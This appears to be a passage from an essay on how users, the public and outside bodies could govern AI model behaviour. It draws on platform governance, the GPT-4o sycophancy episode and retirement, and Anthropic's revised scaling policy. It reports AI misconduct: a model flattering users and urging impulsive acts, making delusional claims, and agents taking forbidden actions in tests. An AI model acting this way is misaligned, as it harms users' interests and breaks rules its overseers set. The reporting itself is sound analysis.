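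Finally, the model answers real users, and its behaviour may depend on details that nobody meant to include in the rule. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a consumer tool that OpenAI had launched in January 2026. They gave it a case in which a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared for all 16 versions of the case without laboratory results, but for none of the 16 that added normal results, although the patient was in just as much danger. The banner may come from software outside the model, so the panel's rule would have to cover the whole product.

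Newer models also miss warning signs. ChatGPT-5.5 missed at least one in 6 of 50 high-risk respiratory cases, according to *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*.

A model may not behave as its written rules say, which weakens the comparison with platforms. A vote on a specification controls less than a successful petition did at LambdaMOO, where a wizard turned the petition into code, though the wizards also had to fill gaps. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes that citizens keep revising the constitution of a national AI model, but it assumes that a developer can train the model to follow the text. The public could also have a say in the training itself, as Bachmann and colleagues propose.

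### Private conversations

Wikipedia's editors can link to the edit they are arguing about, but conversations with an assistant are private. Users also may not know that they have something to complain about. For example, someone who doesn't realise they are in danger can't tell that the assistant should have warned them. Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI similarly argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that people may not notice when they are being manipulated.

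Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in Britain to assess invented medical cases, most of them with a chatbot's help. Two people sent very similar messages describing symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Neither could have discovered the contradiction alone, but the researchers found it because they had collected the transcripts.

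Outsiders can make up for some of this by sending a model the same question a thousand times, which nobody can do with a human moderator. But test questions may not predict what happens with real users. In the same experiment, the models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, while people using them did so in less than 34.5 per cent, partly because the users left out symptoms. Language models playing patients also failed to predict this result. The experiment used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

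Chan wants developers to report regularly on how well their deployed models follow their specifications, in a form that protects users' privacy. That protection would make the reports hard for outsiders to check, which weakens the comparison with Wikipedia, where any reader can examine the evidence. It weakens the comparison with Facebook less, because Facebook's users couldn't see one another's news feeds either.

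### No common task

Wikipedia's editors can often settle an argument by asking what an encyclopedia needs. A programmer and a worried parent, by contrast, may use the same AI model for unrelated purposes and never meet. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies Elinor Ostrom's conditions for shared resources to AI. The first is that a community has clear boundaries around what it shares and who belongs to it, but having an account with the same AI company doesn't give people a shared project.

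The users of a general-purpose model have no common task, so they can't govern it by Wikipedia's kind of consensus, which requires weighing arguments against an agreed purpose. Votes and citizens' assemblies are still possible, since the citizens of a country have no common task either. People who use a model for the same work, such as the nurses in one hospital, could also agree on rules for that work.

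Beltoft and colleagues suggest marking provisions of their constitution as "contested" when people still disagree about them, and printing the minority's version beside the majority's. A disagreement would qualify only if it survived informed discussion, was shared by a group rather than a few individuals, and concerned values rather than facts.

Whether a failing inhaler is dangerous is a question of fact, but whether an assistant should mention the danger to someone who only wanted an e-mail is partly a question of values. When a provision is contested, Beltoft and colleagues would let a model present both sides, follow the majority's version by default or refer the matter to a person. Presenting both sides doesn't help much here, because the assistant has to either give the warning or leave it out.

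### One default for hundreds of millions

A single default in ChatGPT may affect hundreds of millions of people, but they don't all have to keep it. Facebook's users all had to accept the same terms, whereas many of OpenAI's rules for models are only defaults. If the panel's health warning were one of them, a doctor could turn it off and the developer of a fitness app could make it more cautious.

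This difference changes only the design, and makes some decisions easier because people who lose a vote can opt out. The panel would have to decide both what its rule requires and who may override it. The default would still matter a great deal, because the person with the failing inhaler may never have thought about the setting.

The instructions that operators, the businesses building on a model, give it are harder for the public to see. Chan suggests that operators could publish their own specifications, since they often know more about their field than the developer does. Gowder's plan for overlapping bodies at several levels would suit this. One body could set the default, and others could adapt it for a country or a profession.

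### People who never use the model

If a parent asks an assistant about a child's fever and it misses an emergency, the child suffers. A model can also affect people who have no connection to the user. Agents that the Wikimedia Foundation attributed to OpenAI may have contributed to the Wikimedia outage of May 2026, which could have affected readers who had never used ChatGPT.

An AI agent that breaks the law may also harm people who never chose to use it. A 2026 forum post, *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, reports tests of 16 models in scenarios that all involved something the models' makers prohibit in their usage policies. Every model took forbidden actions. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 2 per cent of runs and Grok 4.3 in 79 per cent. Usage policies are separate from model specifications, and the tests don't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary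 use.

Users might vote for rules that benefit them at other people's expense, such as letting a model gather more information about private individuals, so they should not decide alone. The same is true of platform users, which is why Gowder's proposed councils include non-users.

The comparison between platforms and models still holds, but more people need a say in how a model behaves. Choosing participants by lottery from a country's whole population would include non-users, though not people abroad. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent people who lack technical knowledge, but someone would have to choose the groups.

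### Confidential evidence and expert judgement

Some safety rules depend on information that a developer can't safely publish, so an open vote on those rules won't work. Chan points out that a list of what a company monitors could help attackers get past its filters. People could hardly vote on exactly which dangerous laboratory instructions a model should withhold without seeing the instructions. A small body could still review the evidence in private, as Wikipedia's elected arbitrators did when they reconsidered Fram's ban, though they saw only an edited version of it.

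The need for expertise is less of an obstacle, because experts can supply the facts and leave the choice to others. Suppose 1,000 users mention a symptom and ten of them are in danger. A cautious model warns 200 people, including nine of the ten. A less cautious one warns 50, including seven of the ten. Doctors can estimate these numbers, but they can't tell from their training whether warning two more people in danger is worth 148 more false alarms, so a public panel could decide that.

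Better engineering can sometimes reduce both kinds of error. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, its advice was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies and too urgent in 83 of 128 responses to minor complaints. The 64 emergency responses covered only two conditions, asthma and a complication of diabetes. The tool recognised four better-known emergencies, including stroke, every time.

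Governing a model therefore requires experts and the public to divide the work. A developer could abuse this division by describing a choice about values as a technical one. Bachmann and colleagues propose that the public should also decide how much weight each group's preferences receive, perhaps through a council that takes expert advice.

### Models that last only months

A new model may behave differently even if nobody has changed the rules. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted answers with a disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3 per cent for the one 2022 model they tested to 0.97 per cent for the 2025 models.

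The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so the newer models may still have given useful warnings. They also couldn't tell whether companies had chosen to drop the disclaimers or had lost them through other changes. If a public panel had voted for disclaimers in 2022, the disclaimers could have disappeared without anyone repealing the panel's decision.

Public decisions can also take too long. An assembly like the one Ovadya proposed for Facebook could last almost three months, and by then a developer may have replaced the model its members studied. But a rule about values can still apply to later models. A developer can give each new model the same test, as Guo and Wolfe did with six models, and delay any model that does worse at following the assembly's rule.

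Because models are replaced quickly, a public decision needs tests that later models must also pass. Rapid replacement also gives the panel regular chances to correct its mistakes. If the first version of the health rule produced too many false alarms, the panel could revise it before the next model came out.

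## What power do the users of AI models have over developers?

Users of AI models have no vote on how developers run the models, but they can complain, leave or stop paying. In 2025 OpenAI twice reversed a decision about its GPT-4o model after users objected. In April it withdrew an update that made the model flatter its users, and in August it brought the model back a day after removing it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and did not reverse that decision despite a larger protest.

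### The update that flattered people

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. It admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version tried too hard to please, which researchers call sycophancy. The model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

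The cause was partly how OpenAI used its customers' ratings. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

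An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up a tenth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer comes out ahead whenever ratings count for more than a third of the total, even though nobody has decided to reward flattery.

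Before OpenAI launched the update, a few of its expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. But the model had scored well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted those users over its testers and went ahead. It later described this decision as "the wrong call" and promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block future launches, even when trial users were happy.

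### How GPT-4o came back, and how it went

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT the same day. According to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*, OpenAI said that people would no longer have to pick a model for each task. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) pointed out that there was no notice period. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called the reaction the largest user backlash in the company's history.

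The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told users on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers, and that the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August every paying customer had it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He also admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on for work "was a mistake", in a post quoted by Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025).

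Subscribers had won back the option to select the old model, but they still didn't fully control which model answered them. In September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever one the user had chosen.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that its newer models offered the warmth and help with creative work that people had missed, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). That figure may understate demand, because only paying customers could choose the model. If OpenAI counted all users and one in 20 paid, the share among paying users would be 2 per cent.

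Fifteen days was also short for "plenty of notice". When OpenAI retired two other little-used models later in 2026, it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* had argued in August 2025 that people deserved at least several months.

Protesters had been using the hashtag #keep4o since August. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag, written in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the February retirement. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, about ten posts each, so they can't show what most users thought. The February protest was larger and better organised than the one in August, with petitions, but OpenAI did not restore the model.

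Users' demand in August was easier to grant than the one in February. OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for other businesses, so it could quickly put the model back in the menu, and it had clearly misjudged how customers would react. By February, it had used the extra six months to build a replacement, and most people had moved to it.

### What it costs to leave

Someone who switches from ChatGPT to a rival doesn't lose touch with friends, so they don't need to wait for others to leave first, as Facebook users did. But they do lose things of their own, including their saved conversations, whatever ChatGPT remembers about them, and the time they spent learning how to get good answers from it.

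In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first days of the protest. About 13 per cent described depending on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, and 27 per cent described an emotional attachment. One person had named the model Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Exporting old conversations would not have helped this user, because no rival offered the same model. Lai found few posts about moving elsewhere and suggests that people protested because leaving did not seem possible.

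Workplace contracts can remove the choice altogether. Another person in Lai's sample was "stuck on a teams account" without GPT-4o. An employer or university usually picks the service, and under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, the organisation's workspace also controls whether older models are turned on for a limited time. An employee who dislikes a new model has to persuade the employer before the developer will notice.

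Users who can leave differ in how much their departure matters to the developer. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August for people who paid. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, linked the reversal to lost subscriptions, while OpenAI cited only feedback from subscribers. A free user who leaves may even save the developer money, because every answer uses computing power.

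### What complaints and ratings can do

ChatGPT gives its users no common place to meet, so they organised their protest on Reddit and X. Unlike Reddit's moderators, who could close their forums, ChatGPT's users had nothing to shut down. Their protest worked by embarrassing OpenAI and putting its sales at risk.

How OpenAI made the change seems to have shaped what people demanded. Lai found language about rights in 28 per cent of posts that mentioned losing a choice and 15 per cent of the others. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", the share was 52 per cent. These are correlations in a small sample, but they suggest that some of the anger was about the lack of consent and would have remained even if GPT-5 had been friendlier.

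Ratings give users another kind of influence, which the flattery episode shows can be strong but which is hard to use on purpose. A person who presses thumbs-up is judging one answer and can't know how OpenAI will weigh the rating or what else it might change. Withholding ratings wouldn't achieve much either, because ChatGPT would still work without them, whereas Reddit relies on its members for anything new to read. OpenAI also trains on examples written by people it chooses or by other models, and it scores answers for accuracy and safety as well as popularity.

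In April 2025, ChatGPT users' ratings helped to make the model flatter people, and the same users' complaints helped to get the update withdrawn. Users can explain what is wrong in a complaint, while a rating only records whether they liked an answer. OpenAI seemed to recognise this at the time in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it blamed the flattery on focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to explore "broader, democratic feedback" on how ChatGPT behaves by default.

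### Open weights as a fork

Some protesters wanted a copy of GPT-4o that OpenAI could not take away. Of the 27,560 posts in Wu's collection that made a specific demand, 976 (3.5 per cent) asked for the model to be preserved long term or for ways to run it independently, such as open weights. Far more posts asked OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility (46 per cent) or to keep the model available (42 per cent).

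The Spanish Wikipedia's editors forked their encyclopedia in 2002, but users could not fork GPT-4o because they did not have its weights. They could only try to imitate it with a different model. The two open-weight models that OpenAI had published in August 2025 were no substitute, since they handle only text and GPT-4o also worked with speech and images. Open models still trail the best closed ones, but that gap matters less to someone who misses a particular model's personality than to a company that needs the most capable system.

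The closest users could get to a fork was using GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. But Wu reports that on 17 February 2026 OpenAI removed the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT. The most recent version left was a fixed copy from November 2024, so people who had grown used to the later one could not get it back.

Open weights would also have made the flattery harder to undo. OpenAI was able to replace the April update for everyone within days because it controlled every copy. If OpenAI had published the weights, anyone who enjoyed the flattery could have kept the model, and other companies could have kept offering it.

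### Business customers, governments and staff

Businesses got by default much of what individual users had to protest for. Companies that used the API kept access to the older models in August 2025, under a published policy on retiring models. In February 2026, organisations on ChatGPT's Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could keep using GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, seven weeks longer than everyone else, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Businesses were also a growing source of income. Altman told reporters that API revenue had roughly doubled in the two days after GPT-5 came out, while ChatGPT's users were protesting.

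Unlike customers, governments can compel a developer to act. For example, a law could require a minimum notice period or independent tests for flattery. None of OpenAI's posts about GPT-4o mentions pressure from a regulator, so neither episode tests this power. Governments may also want things that users don't, such as models that refuse to criticise the government.

Employees know what is happening before the public does, and a developer may struggle to replace them. Even so, OpenAI overruled the testers who doubted the April update. Employees of AI companies have also acted together in public, publishing a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 ("frontier" is the industry's word for its most advanced models). Signatories had to prove where they worked, with a company e-mail address or other evidence. This made the letter more credible than a hashtag, since anyone can open an account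 on X. Like a petition from users, however, the letter could not bind the companies.

Employees do not necessarily want what users want. Wu records that one signatory, listed as "Roon" of OpenAI's technical staff, had written the previous November that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". If staff had had more power, OpenAI might have retired GPT-4o sooner.

### Does user pressure make models behave better?

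The case against relying on users is that they can approve of behaviour that harms them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in people's judgement instead of giving better answers. Days before launching GPT-5, OpenAI said that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, but it then restored the model because customers asked for it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern in itself.

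There is some evidence of serious harm. Platformer reported that The Wall Street Journal examined 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online and found dozens, a tiny fraction, in which the system made delusional claims to someone who appeared to believe them. Conversations people choose to post are not typical, so this sample can't show how common the problem was or whether GPT-4o was worse than other models.

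Users also had reasons for wanting to keep GPT-4o that didn't depend on whether their attachment to it was healthy. One person in Lai's study had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice "a huge blow". In Wu's collection, 37 per cent of the posts that gave a reason mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, but 29 per cent appealed to users' rights and 28 per cent said that no equivalent model existed. These shares are approximate because Wu used GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, to sort the posts and had not finished checking the results.

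Users' dependence on a model can strengthen the argument for changing it gradually. Willison relays a point by Casey Fiesler, a professor who studies technology ethics, that a model should be more careful with advice about people's lives, but that suddenly losing its support could hurt someone who already relies on it. A developer could therefore refuse to preserve a harmful trait and still owe its users notice and help with the transition.

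Pressure from users brought some improvements. OpenAI says that user feedback shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Such settings suit users whose preferences differ. Futurism's *What Obsession?* reports that Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said some people loved GPT-4o while others strongly preferred GPT-5. Users are well placed to judge whether a change has broken their work or whether they like a model's tone. They are less able to tell whether a model that agrees with them is giving bad advice, so developers need evidence other than user approval to judge that.

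### How much of this Steinsson's theory explains

The GPT-4o case fits Steinsson's point that users need to secure their influence in institutions early. In August 2025 users won a promise of notice before the model was retired, but OpenAI could decide how much notice to give and did not have to consult them. When the company next wanted to retire the model, users could appeal only to that promise. Businesses kept access for longer, which also fits Steinsson's prediction that important platforms favour commercial customers, though those customers may simply have paid for more stability.

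Steinsson's prediction about size fits less well. ChatGPT already had about 700 million weekly users when OpenAI gave way within a day. He could answer that users' power depends on whether they have an alternative, and ChatGPT had strong competitors. But many of the protesters saw no competitor as an alternative, and OpenAI still listened to them.

The theory's claims about network effects and unpaid contributors mostly do not apply here. ChatGPT's users are closer to a shop's customers than to Wikipedia's editors. They can individually take their money elsewhere, but even acting together, they could not withdraw the work that keeps the service running.

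## Which lessons can AI developers use?

ChatGPT's users will get a formal say in its rules only if OpenAI offers one or a law requires it. A developer that wants to share power with users could learn from the platforms' mistakes and the few arrangements that worked.

### Lessons that carry over

A developer should not set a quorum that voters cannot realistically meet. Facebook's 30 per cent quorum kept all three of its votes from binding the company. Under the same rule, an assistant with 500 million users would need 150 million votes and would be no more likely to get them. A developer worried that a few enthusiasts will decide for everyone could require a minimum margin of "yes" votes over "no" votes, as Usenet did, or choose participants at random and set no quorum.

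An AI developer should publish what participants can decide before anyone takes part. Facebook let people vote on its documents but not its products. LambdaMOO's wizards promised to leave social questions to the players, but could not define the line between social and technical questions. In Ovadya's Belfer Center paper, the company first sets the question and its own commitment, then hands both to a neutral organiser. The developer should also say whether people are choosing a firm rule or a default that users can change, and which later models the decision will cover.

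Whoever chooses the questions for a public vote can leave out the most important one. Bachmann and colleagues want the public to help decide whether anyone should use AI for a given purpose at all, a question that a developer is unlikely to put to a vote. Gowder argues that nobody can list in advance every group with a stake in the rules. In his plan for social media, groups could ask a global council for their own council, and if it refused, regional councils could overrule it by majority vote.

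Participants should also get an answer, with reasons, by a fixed date. Meta must give the Oversight Board such an answer within 60 days, but it doesn't have to give one to its community forums. Gowder would require companies to reply publicly to every proposal from a council. A government that found the reply unconvincing might consider legislation. An AI developer can meet a 60-day deadline for answering even if the change has to wait for the next model.

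Finally, developers should pay people for governance work that goes on for months. MediaMOO's elected council dissolved itself partly because deliberation took too much time. Wikipedia's editors work unpaid, but they share a project, unlike the users of a general-purpose model. Gowder proposes paying council members enough, by local standards, to make the job attractive, and providing staff and training. Most members would serve six months, renewable once, while a few would stay for about five years to preserve the council's experience.

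Gowder answers the objection about cost by pointing to reports that Facebook spent $13 billion on content moderation over five years. At $20,000 each per year, 3,000 council members would cost $60 million, or about 2 per cent of Facebook's average annual spending on moderation. An independent body should handle the money, so that the developer can't stop paying people who disagree with it.

### Lessons that need changes

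Reddit's forums and Wikipedia's language editions set their own rules within common limits. Groups that use an AI model could do the same. This is technically easy, since a hospital and a school can give the same model different instructions. Deciding who speaks for the group and who protects everyone else is harder. Gowder proposes local councils of up to about 50 people chosen by lot, with about 80 per cent from the community the council represents and the rest from the wider population. Outsiders on such a council might have raised the alarm earlier at Croatian Wikipedia.

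One group's settings for an AI agent can also harm people outside the group. Gowder suggests that a committee of moderators from other large forums handle a similar problem on Reddit. The committee could slow down posting in a harmful forum, but would have to publish its reasons. Organisations that use the same model could review one another's settings in this way. Garrido-Merchán includes graduated penalties among the principles for governing AI collectively. For example, a group might lose one exemption after a first breach and all of them after several.

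Public review of individual cases would need bigger changes to work for AI models. The Oversight Board can order Meta to restore a post, but by the time anyone reviews an assistant's bad answer, the user may already have acted on it. The conversation is also private, so reviewers would need the user's permission and would have to remove identifying details. They should also ask the model the same question many times to see whether the answer was a fluke.

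A binding ruling on a single answer would therefore achieve little, but published reasons could still help. Gowder thinks that even on platforms, appeals are mainly useful for showing how well the rules work, creating precedents and making it harder for a company to abandon its rules under pressure. Compensating individuals is a lesser purpose in Gowder's view, because few people suffer seriously from losing a post.

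### One moral question, four designs

Suppose an assistant has 500 million users. When someone asks whether assisted dying should be legal, it sets out the main arguments and declines to take a side. Its developer wants to change it so that, if asked, it says which arguments it finds stronger. Suppose 30 per cent of users support this change and 70 per cent oppose it. These figures, like those in the table, are assumptions.

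| Design | Who takes part | Time | Result | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open vote | 950,000 users who choose to vote | 6 weeks | 63% for the change | The developer, unless it has made the vote binding |
| Randomly selected assembly | 100 people, paid for six days' work | 3 months | 58% for a compromise | The developer, if it explains why |
| Elected delegates | 20 delegates for 50 million users | A year to set up, then 2 months per decision | 52% for the change | The developer, or new delegates after an election |
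| Case-reviewing board | 20 appointed experts, five per case | 3 months per case | Advice to limit the change | The developer |

The open vote is quick and anyone can take part, but here it produces the opposite of what most users want. Supporters care more about the question and are four times as likely to vote. About 600,000 of the 150 million supporters vote, compared with 350,000 of the 350 million opponents. People who open extra accounts could distort the result further.

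A simple lottery among all users would give the assembly about 30 supporters, with the number falling between 21 and 39 about 19 times out of 20. The members then hear from doctors, disability campaigners, religious groups and bereaved relatives, and some change their minds. In this example, 58 members back a compromise in which the assistant stays neutral unless a user turns on a setting that lets it give opinions. Under Ovadya's thresholds, the developer could refuse a proposal with 58 per cent support but would have to explain why. The briefings are another weak point, because organisers could tilt the result by inviting more persuasive speakers from one side.

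Frazier proposes elected delegates for Meta. New users would answer a survey, and the company would suggest "federations" of people with similar views on matters such as privacy. Each large enough federation would send a delegate, whose vote would count in proportion to the federation's number of members. Suppose one user in ten joins a federation. If delegates for 26 million people support a change and delegates for 24 million oppose it, the change passes.

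If the members think like other users, 35 million of the 50 million disagree with that result. They may have chosen their federation for its stance on privacy without considering assisted dying. The developer could also influence the outcome through the survey questions and the federations it suggests. But delegates can study the rules for years, which few ordinary users will do.

The board reviews individual cases instead of asking users what they want. Suppose the developer tries out the change, 12,000 people submit conversations, and the board reviews six. It finds that the assistant helped a philosophy student but pressed its opinion on someone who had just received a terminal diagnosis. It advises the developer to keep the assistant neutral with people who may be considering assisted dying for themselves. A yes-or-no vote would not have revealed this difference. However, the board sees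 only conversations that people chose to share, and nobody elected its members.

The assembly is the best of the four at deciding this question, because its members have to learn about the subject and then weigh values against each other. Ovadya cites a guide from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that recommends assemblies for such dilemmas. The board is better at finding problems for the assembly to consider, and Ovadya suggests that a body like the Oversight Board could choose subjects for assemblies. Under Gowder's plan, local councils could also propose different defaults for countries where assisted dying is legal and countries where it is a crime.

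### What developers had adopted by October 2026

By October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had consulted outsiders about AI through public comments, pilot studies, outside reviewers or forums. The companies did not promise in advance, in any of these programmes, to carry out what participants decided.

Anthropic gave outsiders a more formal role in its work on severe risks. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), outside experts review some of the company's reports on the dangers of its models. The experts may publish their disagreements and say whether the company has removed too much from the public version of a report. They can't stop a release, so their role is still one of consultation.

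Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has actual authority. According to the company's document *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the five trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors. But users don't choose the trustees.

### Promises that a company can repeal

In all four designs, the developer can overrule the result unless something outside the company holds it to its promise. The power to repeal the arrangement should therefore lie outside the company, except in emergencies. Facebook kept that power and, acting under its own rules, used it in December 2012 to end user votes.

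Anthropic later withdrew a different kind of promise. In September 2023 it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for preventing catastrophes such as the use of AI to make biological weapons. The policy listed levels of capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if a model was about to reach a level before its safeguards were ready.

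On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped this commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the commitment always had exceptions. The policy's first version allowed one in an "extreme emergency", and the second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same level without equivalent protection.

Anthropic's main reason was competition, because it argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons from its experience with the policy. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results did little to persuade other companies or governments to act, and governments had moved slowly. One company might also be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by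 RAND, a research organisation, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had and promised regular public reports on risk. It would still delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. If all competitors with such models had strong safeguards, it would delay its own model until its safeguards matched theirs. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

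Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the original promise. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz also objects that the old exception applied when a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to, but Anthropic may now cross one first. He accepts that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the pledge later, but gives the company's new commitments less weight as a result.

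Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, answered some of this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though he admitted it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". The original terms support him. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* records that the company's board could approve changes after consulting the Trust. But the pledge reassured people because they expected Anthropic to keep it even when that was expensive, and some Anthropic staff had encouraged that expectation.

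Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better for a company to admit that it won't keep a commitment than to leave the commitment in place. They also note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level. Still, they think a pause would have been a much stronger warning to the world than a report that calls the risk too high while the company carries on.

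The comparison with Facebook is imperfect. Facebook overrode its users' vote, while Anthropic had never promised the public a vote. Facebook also didn't claim that keeping user votes would let more dangerous companies get ahead. But both companies could withdraw their promises by following procedures they controlled.

### Four ways to make a promise binding

A developer could sign a contract with an independent organisation, promising to carry out an assembly's decision or pay a large penalty. Ordinary terms of service would be a poor place for this promise, because companies usually reserve the right to change them. The organisation would need its own money to go to court. The contract should also require the assembly participants' consent before the two sides can agree to cancel it. Meta accepted a similar limit on its right to remove some of the Oversight Board's powers.

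A law is harder to escape, and it can also bind a developer's competitors, which would address Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. But these laws let developers decide much of what the plans contain, and they don't give users a vote. In *Democracy On, Not Just Around, the Internet*, Schneider (2024) suggests requiring platforms to reserve board seats for users, as some countries require companies to do for employees. He also warns that serious American legislation on technology has been "vanishingly rare".

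Changing a company's legal form can help if the new form gives users votes. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has a public purpose as well as a commercial one, but this form doesn't give its users votes. A cooperative can give users a vote. Users of Social.coop, a small social media service that Schneider co-founded, pay for the service and take part in its decisions. A cooperative would struggle to raise the money to train a leading AI model, and Schneider wants company law changed so that such groups can raise capital more easily.

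An independent trust can hold a veto without running the company. Anthropic already has a trust, but it can veto only some decisions. Since April 2026 the trustees have had to approve the outside experts who review the company's risk reports. Changes to the policy itself still need only the board's approval "in consultation with" the Trust. The trustees could not block a change, though they could replace some directors afterwards. Anthropic could fix this by requiring the Trust's consent to weaken a commitment.

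The Trust would still be independent of users as well as investors. According to Anthropic, existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and none has a financial stake in it. Schneider suggests that users could elect some members of Meta's Oversight Board, or that Meta could choose users at random and pay them to serve. An AI developer could fill some of a trust's seats by either method.

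The best way to protect most rules is probably a contract that requires the developer to get a trust's consent before changing them, because a company can set this up without waiting for a legislature. A law that covers every developer would work better for commitments that put a company at a disadvantage when its rivals ignore them.

### Who should decide about severe risks?

A developer might accept these limits on how its assistant talks about assisted dying but still want the final say on biological weapons. The developer has test results that it can't safely publish, and it may have to withdraw a feature within hours. Voters might choose a more permissive model without understanding what it could help someone do.

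Critics answer that the developer profits from releasing the model. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports, which they call "grading its own homework". Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Its policy says outside bodies should probably decide whether each leading developer has made a good enough case that its systems are safe.

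A developer could be free to tighten a safety rule at once but need outside consent to relax one. Gowder's plan divides power in a similar way, since companies would keep writing their own rules but an 80 per cent majority of regional councils could block a change. For severe risks, a small expert body with access to the confidential evidence would have to replace the councils. This body should also review emergency restrictions after a month or so, because a model that refuses too many questions about viruses could delay vaccine research.

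If only one developer accepted this arrangement, the outside body might make it wait while less careful competitors released similar models, which is the problem Anthropic described.
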